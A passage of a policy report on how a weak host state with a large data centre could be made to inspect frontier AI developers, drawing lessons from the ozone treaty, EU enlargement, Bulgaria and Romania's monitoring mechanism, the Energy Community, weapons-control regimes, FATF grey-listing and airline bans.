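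Funding clearly helped developing countries give up CFCs. The EU paid a smaller share of its new members' costs, and many of them had trouble spending the grants because of poor planning. Rich countries have a common interest in detecting disease early, as they do in protecting the ozone layer, yet they gave the weakest health systems little support. A common interest in frontier AI safety would therefore not guarantee that anyone paid for the host state's inspectors.

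Measurement is probably the feature that AI negotiators can most improve. Other countries could check tonnes of CFCs or count sewage works, but governments could be generous in assessing their own "capacity to respond". The Trade Facilitation Agreement had a different problem, because a scheduled date in its database counts as evidence that work at the border has been done. Automatic loss of an exemption also depends on measurement. The old nuclear protocol contained a clause that would end the protocol, but it also removed the inspections that might have shown when the clause applied.

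The ozone case makes its exceptions look somewhat better designed than they were, because refrigerator factories could switch to substitutes and keep operating once these were available at a reasonable price. A host state that lacks a trained inspector can't simply buy a substitute, though it can borrow an inspector.

### Which AI duties could wait

Frontier AI changes much faster than sewage treatment. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after a two-year extension like those under the health regulations, and about two after a ten-year grace period like the Montreal Protocol's. The trend may well stop before then, but granting ten years would mean relying on that.

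Some harm from delaying AI rules would also be permanent, whereas a polluted river can recover after a town opens its treatment plant. If a tenant trains a dangerous model during the transition period and copies it abroad, an inspection the following year cannot bring it back. The host state can therefore put off some of its duties longer than others.

- Registration should apply from the first day. It is the equivalent of the initial report that the old nuclear protocol left out.
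- The right of entry should also come first, even if every inspector is a foreigner for several years. The state could take perhaps five years to train its own.
- Customs officers need to track chips before they are fully trained, because later controls will not recover a shipment that has left.
- Serious incidents need a working contact point from the start, as in the health regulations.
- Model evaluation can wait if another laboratory supplies the results, and licensing of developers can wait until there is one.
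- Large fines could follow once the courts are ready, but the government must be able to suspend a tenant at once.

In most of these cases, the delay would change who does the work, but the data centre would stay under inspection. A country without a large data centre could have something closer to the revised nuclear protocol, with a short yearly declaration and a duty to report any decision to approve one. That decision would end the exemption. The regime should then check electricity connections and chip sales itself, because a government that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to overlook a new data centre.

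Each transition period for the host state could end on a fixed date or when the state approved a second data centre, whichever came first. Members might vote to allow one extension of a year if foreign inspectors already had access. If donors were late in funding training, the extension would prolong the state's dependence on those inspectors but would not benefit the tenants.

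## Whether adopted rules are enforced

By the end of a transition period, the host state would probably have passed the law it had promised, because its parliament could quickly copy a provision giving inspectors the right to enter data centres. Whether inspectors would use that right is harder to predict. Other members could read the statute from abroad but would struggle to find out whether anyone had inspected the data centre.

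### Copied institutions

Governments can gain a good deal from institutions that only appear to work. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) asks how poor countries and their donors can work on development for so long and still build so little administrative ability. Part of its answer is "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government adopts the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, and the form hides a lack of function. A book chapter on the same theme, also titled *Looking like a state* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock), describes how "looks like" comes to substitute for "does".

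The host state could easily end up with a regulator that resembles those abroad but doesn't check whether companies follow the rules. It might set up an AI Safety Authority with a statute modelled on the EU's, a director who speaks at conferences, and a register listing one data centre. Donors would like the authority because it resembles their own regulators, and the minister could show it to the certifying body. Without anyone having to lie, the data centre's operator would file a form every quarter and an official would stamp it, while the tenants' logs went unread.

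Outsiders can make things worse by expecting too much too soon. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this "premature load bearing" and argue that it weakens local learning and political support for change. If ten new inspectors had to judge a foreign developer's training run in their first month, they would probably sign whatever the operator gave them. They might then keep doing so, because nothing bad had happened to them the first time.

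Pritchett and colleagues expect Haiti or Liberia to need many decades to match India's administrative ability and millennia to match Singapore's. The estimate of millennia is better read as a criticism of present methods than as a forecast, since Singapore itself needed only a few decades. It also covers whole states, and a country can have one good agency inside a poor administration. To enforce AI rules, the host state needs a competent AI inspectorate much more than it needs competent ministries in unrelated areas such as agriculture.

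### The EU's eastern members after they joined

The EU's eastern enlargement gave candidate countries a good opportunity to adopt rules on paper without enforcing them, because they had to pass a huge body of foreign law within a few years. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expected compliance to slip once the countries had joined.

Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, found that during their first four years in the EU, virtually all the new members had a better record on infringements of EU law, according to official figures, than virtually all the old ones.

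Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to every enlargement since 1973. They counted reasoned opinions, the formal letters the European Commission sends when it has failed to settle a suspected breach earlier. Their data included more than 12,000 cases. Raw totals would have been misleading because the number of EU laws a state could break rose more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010, so they compared the new members' yearly average with the median for the old members. If the median old member received 20 reasoned opinions in a year and the new members averaged 15, the new members would score 75 percent.

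In three of the four rounds of EU enlargement, the new members complied with EU law consistently better than the old members over their first ten years. The exception was Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s and by their sixth year averaged more than twice as many reasoned opinions as the old members. The eastern countries had similarly weak administrations and were even poorer, yet Lithuania, Latvia and Slovakia became some of the best performers in the EU. Poland did much worse, and Bulgaria and Romania were in the middle of the eastern group.

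Börzel and Sedelmeier were left with one explanation for the eastern members' good compliance, which was that they had been supervised much more strictly before joining than Greece, Spain or Portugal. The good compliance was probably not temporary, because in earlier enlargements the pattern of the first ten years mostly persisted. Transition periods did not explain it either, because the eastern members had only slightly more exemptions than most old members.

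The statistical support for this explanation is rather weak. In one of three models, strict conditions before entry had no significant effect on later compliance. In another, they had an effect only when the model controlled for national wealth rather than the quality of the bureaucracy. Only in the model that used absolute numbers of cases was there an effect with either control. The variable also only records which countries joined under strict conditions, so the effect could come from something else those countries had in common.

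### What infringement counts leave out

The European Commission can only count the breaches it knows about. Suppose Country A breaks 100 rules and the Commission learns of 40 breaches, while Country B breaks 200 and the Commission learns of 20. Country B will appear to break half as many rules as Country A, although it actually breaks twice as many. As Tallberg noted, the Commission can tell when a country adopts a law late much more easily than when officials fail to apply one, which it learns about largely through complaints.

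Börzel and Sedelmeier know of no evidence that the figures systematically favour particular countries, and regard them as the best available for comparisons. A similar count would be almost useless for frontier AI. A worker who is refused a rest break knows it and can complain, but nobody outside the data centre would notice a secret training run, so the regime would receive no complaints whether the host state was honest or negligent.

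In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, Falkner and Treib (2008) studied how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia adopted and applied three EU directives on working time and equal treatment at work. They interviewed officials and held group discussions with people affected by the laws. All four countries had passed the working-time rules on time and largely correctly, and their record of passing the three laws was considerably better than that of the older EU members. But many employees worked longer than the law allowed because they needed the extra pay, and employers tended to avoid hiring younger women who might become pregnant. Falkner and Treib call such laws "dead letters". They put Ireland and Italy, two of the older members, in the same group as these four countries.

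Falkner and Treib trace the failure to several weaknesses. Many employees did not know their rights, or feared dismissal if they used them. Trade unions were weak, and a first ruling from a Czech labour court could take three years. New equality bodies lacked money and standing. Labour inspectorates spent most of their time on safety and undeclared work, and many inspectors had technical training that did not help with discrimination cases. A shortage of inspectors was not the main problem. Employee representatives in Slovakia and Slovenia also accused inspectors of being too close to employers.

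Paying for ten more inspectors may not solve the host state's enforcement problem. The new staff could spend their time on telecom licences, or they could be skilled at cabling but unable to interpret a training log. They would also be working with the same few managers at one data centre year after year.

A broader study, Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama's *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe* (2016), is more encouraging. It used expert reports on 27 EU members, covering the legal text of 65 directives and the practical application of 24. For each directive, it measured the share of provisions that a country had written into law correctly and the share that it applied correctly. Eastern members passed laws faster than western ones, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall in how correctly they wrote or applied them. Eastern members applied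 directives less correctly only in social policy, the field that Falkner and Treib had studied.

Zhelyazkova and colleagues could use only directives for which the Commission had ordered suitable reports. Of the 24 directives with evidence on practice, 14 concerned justice and home affairs and only three concerned the environment. This sample is too narrow to conclude that eastern members apply EU law in general as well as western ones do.

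The gap in social policy disappeared once they took account of how effective each country's government was, so administrative weakness seemed to explain it. Among countries of middling effectiveness, practice was also better when the prime minister's party supported the policy. They conclude that such support was not enough in the weakest administrations. This part of the analysis used only 41 observations, but *Decoupling practical and legal compliance* (2016), an article on the same four policy areas, also finds that practice departs from law because policy makers, whatever they think of the policy, cannot steer those who apply it.

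*When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2018) found that officials often make up for incomplete or ambiguous national laws, particularly where society supports the policy. The host state's telecom officials might therefore start asking useful questions about tenants before parliament passes the statute, but they could not enter the building without it.

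The two ways of measuring compliance can be reconciled. Before joining the EU, the eastern countries built offices that specialised in turning EU texts into national law, and these offices stayed good at it. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) gives this specialised capacity as one reason for the countries' good record after accession. Zhelyazkova and colleagues also found that eastern members passed laws more punctually than Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, even where their administrations were no more effective. A weak state can apparently become good at one narrow task if others insist on it for years. For an AI regime, that task should be inspection, but if the certifying body mostly reviewed statutes, the state would learn to write statutes instead.

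### Bulgaria and Romania under supervision

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in January 2007 while they still had serious problems with corruption and in their courts. The European Commission therefore created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), which its *Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* describes as a transitional measure. The mechanism lasted more than sixteen years.

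After joining the EU, Romania had four benchmarks to meet: reform of the judiciary, an agency to check officials' integrity, and action against corruption in high politics and in local government. Bulgaria had six, including one on organised crime. Commission experts reported on each country twice a year from 2008 to 2012, and usually once a year after that (Sedelmeier and Lacatus, 2019, *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*). The penalties were weak. The accession treaties allowed unspecified "appropriate measures" during the first three years. The Commission mentioned only one concrete penalty, that other members might stop recognising Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and never came close to using it.

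In 2008 Bulgaria lost 520 million euros of EU funds. The Commission had frozen 300 million of this over suspected fraud, and Bulgaria lost the other 220 million when the Commission declined to renew the accreditation of the agencies that paid out the grants. Sedelmeier and Lacatus explain that the Commission used its ordinary powers to protect EU money, which apply to every member state, although many people took the loss for a penalty under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The Commission could not have frozen the funds on the grounds that Bulgaria's courts were slow to reform.

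From 2010, several of the governments keeping Bulgaria and Romania out of the Schengen area made their approval depend on progress under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, although Schengen had its own conditions. This offered the two countries a more valuable reward for progress than they had been offered before. The Netherlands cited the mechanism as one reason for its veto on Bulgaria, according to BNT News' *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023).

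To see whether the reports had any effect, Sedelmeier and Lacatus coded 600 of the Commission's assessments of anti-corruption measures from 2007 to 2015. They scored each from 0 (no progress) to 3 (very good progress or full implementation). Romania's average rose to a high level by 2015, while Bulgaria's improved only modestly, with several setbacks. Both countries faced the same reports and the same delay over Schengen, so outside pressure cannot explain the difference.

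The better explanation is that Romania had created agencies with real powers. One directorate prosecuted corruption, and its prosecutors were independent, well paid and increasingly young. Another agency checked politicians' assets and conflicts of interest. In 2010 the Constitutional Court ruled many of that agency's activities unconstitutional, and the agency stopped work for about seven months. After a highly critical CVM report that July, parliament restored the agency's powers in a weaker form. Sedelmeier and Lacatus conclude that the CVM mainly protected institutions that Romanians had already built, and could do much less where no such institutions existed.

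The scores measure whether a country did what the Commission recommended. Sedelmeier and Lacatus found no clear evidence that corruption itself had fallen.

In January 2017 the European Commission told Romania it needed to meet just twelve more recommendations. Within days a new government issued an emergency decree that would have decriminalised some abuse of office. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew it. But changes to the laws on judges and prosecutors followed, and in 2018 the government had the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, dismissed. The Commission's *Decision of 15.9.2023 repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023) records that Romania reopened questions the Commission had considered closed, and that the Commission added eight recommendations in November 2018. Later governments reversed much of this, and the Commission ended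 the monitoring mechanism in September 2023.

The Commission stopped reporting on Bulgaria under the CVM in October 2019, when it was satisfied with the country's progress but still wanted it to meet some further commitments. According to the European Commission's *Closing of the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2023), Bulgaria's parliament adopted the last of these, a procedure for holding the prosecutor general to account, only in May 2023.

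Since then both countries have had only the yearly rule-of-law review that every EU member gets. In July 2026 the Commission reported that Romanian courts were still closing corruption cases and annulling convictions because of High Court rulings on time limits (Romania Insider, *Actions taken by Romania's High Court criticized under EC's Rule of Law*, 2026). *EU-Rechtsstaatsbericht rechnet mit Zuständen in Justiz ab* (2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice condemned the practice soon afterwards. Bulgaria had made no progress against high-level corruption, according to Frognews' *1 от 8* (2026).

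CursDeGuvernare's *Raportul privind statul de drept* (2026), however, reports the Commission's view that laws Romania passed in 2022 corrected the damaging changes of 2018 and 2019. The courts have also become faster. But only 41 percent of Romanians rate the independence of their courts as fairly or very good, fewer than in earlier years.

Supervisors may become too generous in their assessments. Pech (2026), in *Pangloss in Brussels*, points out that the Commission has described the EU's overall trend on the rule of law as positive every year since 2023, in almost the same words, and argues that its claims do not survive close scrutiny. An AI certifying body would be similarly tempted to be lenient, because every state that failed certification would make the body's own training programme look bad. It should publish how many inspections took place and what inspectors found, so that outsiders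 can form their own view.

Courts are a hard test of supervision because an honest prosecutor can put a minister in prison. AI inspectors would threaten fewer politicians. But journalists and protesters in Romania understood what the government was doing when it weakened the anti-corruption laws, whereas few people would protest if a regulator stopped reading data centre logs.

### Power plants in the Energy Community

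The Energy Community, whose members adopted EU energy law without joining the EU, offers an example of a more familiar kind of inspection. Inspectors know where the power stations are and can measure the sulphur dioxide they emit. The treaty that governments signed in 2005 also gave them about twelve years, until the end of 2017, to apply EU limits on pollution from large plants.

Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, North Macedonia and Serbia chose to meet the limits through national ceilings, which would fall each year until 2027. In 2018, the first year, the coal plants under these ceilings together emitted about six times as much sulphur dioxide as allowed. Emissions were still several times the ceilings in the early 2020s. Serbia finished the necessary equipment at one large plant, Kostolac B, in 2017, but it barely worked for several years and the plant went on polluting.

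The Energy Community's secretariat opened cases against all four in March 2021. It opened another against Montenegro, whose only coal plant stayed open after using up the 20,000 hours it was allowed to run without upgrades. The breaches were clear, but the Energy Community cannot fine a member, and its ministers have seldom used their power to suspend a member's rights. They first used it in 2015, after Bosnia had failed for years to pass a national gas law. They suspended Bosnia's vote on some matters, mainly the budget, and stopped reimbursing its officials for travel to meetings. Bosnia still had no such law in 2024.

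Most members did pass the main electricity laws and set up energy regulators, so the same weak supervision produced better results where compliance was cheaper. Filters for an old coal plant can cost more than €100 million, and closing the plant could leave homes without power in winter. State-owned companies run most of these plants, so governments would have been penalising their own companies. EU membership might have been a large enough reward for complying, but for most of these countries it looked distant and did not depend on whether one power station met the rules.

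In 2021 the environmental group CEE Bankwatch and a Finnish research centre, CREA, estimated that pollution above the legal limits had caused about 12,000 deaths in three years, many of them in the EU. Even neighbours harmed by the breach every day did not get these governments to comply quickly. A host state that tolerated a hidden AI project would expose its neighbours to a risk they could not see.

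The country could manage without the data centre, unlike the coal plants. If the host government suspended a tenant or even the whole operator, it would lose tax revenue, but nobody would lose heating. The country might come to depend on the data centre if local hospitals and ministries moved their systems there, so the licence should require the operator to keep public services running while it shuts out a suspect tenant.

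### Weapons controls for every country

In April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to keep effective controls on the relevant materials, its borders and exports. No state had to sign a new treaty, because UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

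States were supposed to report on their measures within six months. About 130 had reported by April 2006, and about 185 of 193 by 2022. A committee of Security Council members, supported by a small group of experts, records each country's measures in a table. The committee's 2022 review found that states had adopted more of the required measures than before, but that large gaps remained. Eighteen years after making full implementation compulsory, the Council again called it a "long-term task" and extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

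The committee offers help and advice but imposes no penalties. Its tables mostly record laws, and the committee says they do not measure compliance. The figures therefore show how slowly even formal compliance can spread when a duty is legally binding but states face no penalty for ignoring it. Many small states also had little reason to hurry, because they had no weapons materials and needed their lawyers for more urgent work.

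Malaysia is an example of what such a duty can eventually achieve. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, apparently without breaking any Malaysian export law. Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010, partly to carry out the resolution and partly under American pressure. In July 2025 the government used the act to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. The law took six years to pass, but it gave customs officers a legal basis for controlling a product that hardly anyone had in mind in 2004. The host state might benefit from a broad export law long before it can staff an AI inspectorate.

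The Security Council could impose AI rules in this way only if none of its five permanent members vetoed them. That looks unlikely, given what the American delegate told the Council in September 2026.

States join the Chemical Weapons Convention by consent, yet many have been slow to pass the laws it requires. The convention came into force in 1997 and obliges each party to make its prohibitions part of national criminal law. By 2003 only about a third had laws covering all the main areas. The members then adopted an action plan with a deadline of November 2005, and the organisation that runs the convention sent lawyers and model laws to countries that needed them. The share rose steadily but slowly, to about 60 percent of the 193 parties around 2020, when nearly one in five had still reported no laws in any of these areas.

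By then, almost every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had named a national authority to deal with the convention's implementing body, which requires only a letter from a ministry. Passing a law to enforce the convention takes parliamentary time, and a country without a chemical industry often has more urgent bills. The convention gave countries a reason to join, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. But a new member gains access to this trade when it joins, whether or not it has passed the law, so the trade restrictions give it no further incentive to pass it.

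### Supervision before and after the reward

An AI regime could avoid that mistake by requiring at least one full inspection of the data centre before granting a certificate, rather than accepting a statute and an organisation chart as sufficient. The host state's own officials should carry out part of the inspection, even if foreign specialists do the difficult work. The eastern EU members kept the skills they had practised before joining, and the host state would have practised inspection, the skill it needs most, before the certificate was granted.

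After certification, outside reports could probably help the host state's inspectors survive, as the EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism helped Romania's agencies, but only if the inspectors are worth protecting. The regime might ask for a chief inspector with a fixed term and a budget that the minister cannot cut mid-year. The regime should also be able to respond quickly. The Romanian agency that stopped work in 2010 lost about seven months, and a tenant could train a frontier model in much less time.

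Reports alone give a government little reason to enforce rules it is determined to ignore, so it should still risk losing some of the reward. By the earlier figures, the host state's government saves money by neglecting inspections unless it thinks there is at least a 24 percent chance of losing the benefits of membership in a given year. If members had to vote to withdraw a certificate, the chance would probably be lower, because some would want to protect a friend or a supplier. Fakti.bg's *SB on the EC report* (2026) carries a Bulgarian party's statement that the European Commission wants to tie more EU money to the rule of law from 2028, which suggests that the EU has also found reports insufficient.

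A certificate could instead expire every two years unless inspectors confirmed that the work was still going on. Members would then have to act to continue the benefit. This would be harsh on a willing government that had just lost its only two qualified inspectors to better-paid jobs at the data centre. In that case, the regime could send replacements and extend the certificate for a few months if the government let them in.

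## Whether listing and market exclusion change weak states

A certificate that expires every two years influences a government only if losing it would harm the country. Banks and airlines have worked under similar threats for decades. International auditors assess how well a country enforces rules on money laundering or aircraft safety, and foreign banks and governments restrict business with countries that fail. Both systems cover nearly every state, including some of the weakest, so they offer a fair test of the sanction that certification relies on.

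### Onto the grey list and off it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), on which both Trager and Wagman modelled parts of their proposals, works with nine regional bodies to assess more than 200 jurisdictions in turn. Each country agrees a broad timetable with FATF's secretariat at least 18 months before FATF's members discuss its assessment. The country sends details of new laws at least seven months before the assessors visit, and evidence of results about four months before. The assessors typically spend 13 to 16 working days on the visit, mostly in meetings with officials and private firms. They count a new law only if it is in force by the end of the visit.

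Assessors then give each country two sets of marks. Technical compliance measures whether the country has the required laws, institutions and powers. Effectiveness measures how well these work in practice, with a rating of high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes. Canada's 2026 assessment gave it six substantial ratings, five moderate and none low, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). A similar AI assessment would give the host state a good mark for technical compliance if it had a law granting right of entry, but a low mark for effectiveness if nobody had used that right.

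Bad marks can lead to a referral, for example if assessors rate at least six of the 11 outcomes low. The country then usually has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it. If FATF is still dissatisfied, the government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds the country to its public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The blacklist is for more serious cases and currently contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks members to end banking relationships with North Korea altogether (FIN-FSA, *International cooperation*, 2026).

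FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024 and decided in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its reform plan. Experts then visited to check that the reforms were in use, and FATF removed it from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The visit is a fairly weak test, because the experts check that implementation "has begun and is being sustained", not that money laundering has fallen.

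The grey list that FATF (2026) published in June had 22 entries, six of them African. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added no countries, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Four of the remaining 18 are African: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan. More African states were listed during the previous round of assessments. Ibekaku-Nwagwu (2026), in *FATF February 2026 Plenary*, counts 22 of the continent's 54, or 41 percent, listed for an average of about three years each.

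Some weak states get off FATF's list, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo did after four years. But Haiti and South Sudan have been on it since June 2021, and all their deadlines have passed. Syria and Yemen completed their plans on paper in June 2014 but are still listed because FATF considers it too dangerous to send anyone to check. The host state could likewise meet its requirements on paper and still be left without a certificate if certification depended on inspectors who refused to travel there.

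### What listing costs a country

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, and it warns them against cutting off whole groups of customers. Many banks reduce their business there anyway, because a fine for money laundering could exceed what they earn from those customers. The political scientist Julia Morse uses the term "market enforcement" for this process, in which private firms penalize the countries that FATF lists.

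*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF lists a country. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fall by roughly 3 percent of GDP. The estimates are based on quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method called lasso to choose which differences to control for.

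A newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall in foreign money, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when a listing was published. For a host state with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the older estimate would imply $760 million less in foreign money, and the newer one $130 million to $260 million less. The country's income would fall by less than that, because some of the missing money would have been loans it had to repay.

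Some researchers doubt that the market mechanism works as described. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, replicated models that seemed to confirm the mechanism. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a later version as showing that the results depend on the choice of countries and the definition of listing. Several earlier studies found little or no effect on bank flows. On balance, listing probably reduces inflows, but the 7.6 percent estimate looks too high to rely on.

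Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows recover by only 40 to 70 percent after a country is removed from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, so a country with few foreign banks and little foreign investment has less to lose from being listed.

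### New laws, old results

Listing seems to produce legislation. In a 2019 article on FATF's lists, Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard. Her 2021 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, explains that when foreign banks cut their lending, a listed country's own banks lobby the government for new laws.

The laws may not achieve much. The political scientist J. C. Sharman studied why poor countries adopted rules against money laundering in the 2000s, and concluded that coercion, imitation and competition for foreign business explained it better than any benefit to the countries. He and Percy Mistry studied Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, and found that the costs had exceeded the benefits. Small administrations had to pay for financial intelligence units, training and reports, which led to few convictions and recovered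 little money.

Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson later tested whether firms that set up companies follow the rules. They sent thousands of emails to such firms around the world, posing as customers who wanted untraceable companies. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. So pressure had changed some small states, but customers could still find secrecy in countries that FATF was much less likely to punish.

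FATF's own figures point to the same gap between law and practice. Its president said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84 percent of effectiveness outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A similar gap exists for newer rules. In July 2026, FATF reported that 83 percent of surveyed jurisdictions had passed its rule on identifying the parties to cryptocurrency transfers, but many countries were not yet enforcing their cryptocurrency laws effectively, according to The Tribune's *FATF warns criminals exploiting gaps in virtual asset regulation*.

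Angola, Iraq, Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam all left the FATF grey list between 2014 and 2018 but are on it again. Their controls may have deteriorated, but FATF also made its test harder in 2013 by adding the effectiveness ratings, so some of these countries may have left the list because they adopted the required laws and returned because they didn't apply them effectively. Ibekaku-Nwagwu observes that modern laws have not protected African countries from listing, and attributes many of their weaknesses to limited resources and institutions rather than unwillingness.

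Listing can lead a wealthy state to enforce rules more strictly, as Monaco shows. Its courts convicted three people of money laundering in 2021 and 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. FATF put Monaco on its grey list midway through that period, and the government could easily afford to hire more investigators. The host state's government might fear being listed just as much but still have nobody to send to the data centre.

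### Sparing the poorest countries

FATF has partly accepted this criticism. In June 2024 its members approved new listing criteria that relieve pressure on the least developed countries (FATF 2024). In the new round, FATF gives priority to countries with poor marks that are FATF members, have high incomes, or have more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits. It will leave out a least developed country unless members agree that the country poses a significant risk. Even then, the country may get two years to make progress before a decision on listing. FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

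The standards stay the same. FATF has conceded only that failing to meet them does not by itself justify punishing a country publicly, because a small financial system endangers others less and a poor government can do less about it. In October 2026 it went a little further and agreed to tailor assessments of low-capacity countries so they can start with the most useful reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, wants higher standards for big financial centres as well, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

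An AI regime could copy the size test by counting chips instead of bank deposits. Most poor countries would then face no threat of listing. The host state could still be listed, because a data centre with 100,000 chips would be a significant risk under any sensible test. But the state could reasonably ask for the longer observation period if foreign inspectors already had access to the site.

### Grounding a country's airlines

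Aviation bans are blunter than FATF's lists. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors ask several hundred questions on matters from basic aviation law to accident investigation, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions rated satisfactory. The world average has been around 70 percent in recent years. States tend to score better on having laws than on having qualified inspectors or fixing the problems inspectors find. ICAO publishes the scores and warns other governments of urgent dangers, but it cannot ban anyone from flying.

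The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation regulators since 1992, and puts those that fall short of International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US routes under closer inspection, but may not add new ones. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. If the problem is a country's regulator, the EU usually bans every airline that regulator certifies.

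| Country | Restriction | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | US Category 2 | July 2010 | December 2010 |
| Mexico | US Category 2 | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Philippines | EU ban | 2010 | 2013 for the first airline, 2015 for all |
| Thailand | US Category 2 | December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Indonesia | EU ban | 2007 | 2009 for the first airlines, 2018 for all |
| Nepal | EU ban | December 2013 | Still in force in mid-2025 |
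| Democratic Republic of the Congo | EU ban | 2006 | Still in force in mid-2025 |

Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, regained the higher rating within five months in 2010 but lost it again in 2021. Thailand created a new regulator in 2015 and brought in British specialists to help re-examine its airlines. Indonesia passed a new aviation law in 2009, and its ICAO score rose from about 45 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2017. These governments got the restrictions lifted by changing how their regulators worked, and many countries have done less than that to satisfy FATF.

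The Democratic Republic of the Congo had much less reason to try to get its airlines off the EU ban list, because foreign airlines already connect Kinshasa with Europe. The same government completed FATF's action plan in four years, perhaps because almost every importer and bank needs to send money abroad. The two sets of reforms differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. In general, the countries that stayed banned longest had the least to lose from the ban and the weakest administrations, so it is hard to tell which kept them banned.

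It is also unclear how much safer the bans made passengers. Indonesia's higher score suggests real progress, but flying became safer in most of the world over the same years. In October 2018, four months after the last Indonesian airlines left the EU list, a Lion Air jet crashed and killed 189 people. Boeing's flight-control software was the main cause, though investigators also found maintenance failings. Nepal's ICAO score had reached about 70 percent by 2022, but the EU kept the ban, partly because the same authority regulates aviation and runs the airports. The ban kept Nepali airlines out of Europe, but Nepalis still had to fly on them, and a crash at Pokhara in January 2023 killed all 72 people on board.

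### Treaties with and without penalties

Finance and aviation might be unusual fields. In a 2022 article that Trager and colleagues draw on, Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved across many more fields, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, while those on trade and finance had consistently worked.

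Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty designs. Arrangements for transparency, complaints and oversight made no clear difference. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that appeared to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This supports certification with penalties over a treaty that relies on reports alone.

This finding may not apply to a frontier AI treaty. A trade treaty succeeds if trade grows, and companies have good reason to trade more once tariffs fall. A frontier AI treaty would require companies to give up profitable projects, which makes it more like an environmental treaty. The study also provides little evidence about governments that lack the capacity to comply.

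### Where members could stop AI

The finance and aviation systems both depend on controlling what crosses a border. A bank in New York can refuse a transfer, and a banned aircraft cannot land at Frankfurt undetected. An AI model can reach users in Frankfurt as a file or through a server in a third country, so members could not be sure of keeping it out, even with an import ban.

Exclusion also protects members less in AI than in aviation. If the EU bans a dangerous airline, Europeans can avoid it even if the airline's regulator never improves. But if members stop dealing with a host state, a tenant could keep training a dangerous model in a data center there. Members would still be exposed to the model, and they may also have lost access for their inspectors, who provided the best supervision the state had.

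An import ban would put little pressure on a government whose companies sell no AI abroad, though such a country often has nothing to inspect either. The host state has more at stake because its data centre earns up to $1.75 billion a year, mostly from foreign customers, at the rent of $2 per chip per hour used earlier. If a listing drove away 5 percent of those customers, the operator would lose about $88 million a year, far more than the $12 million that enforcement costs. The operator might then lobby for a proper inspectorate, as banks in listed countries lobby for new laws, and offer to pay for it through a common fund. It might equally lobby for an inspectorate that satisfied the assessors but did not interfere with its tenants.

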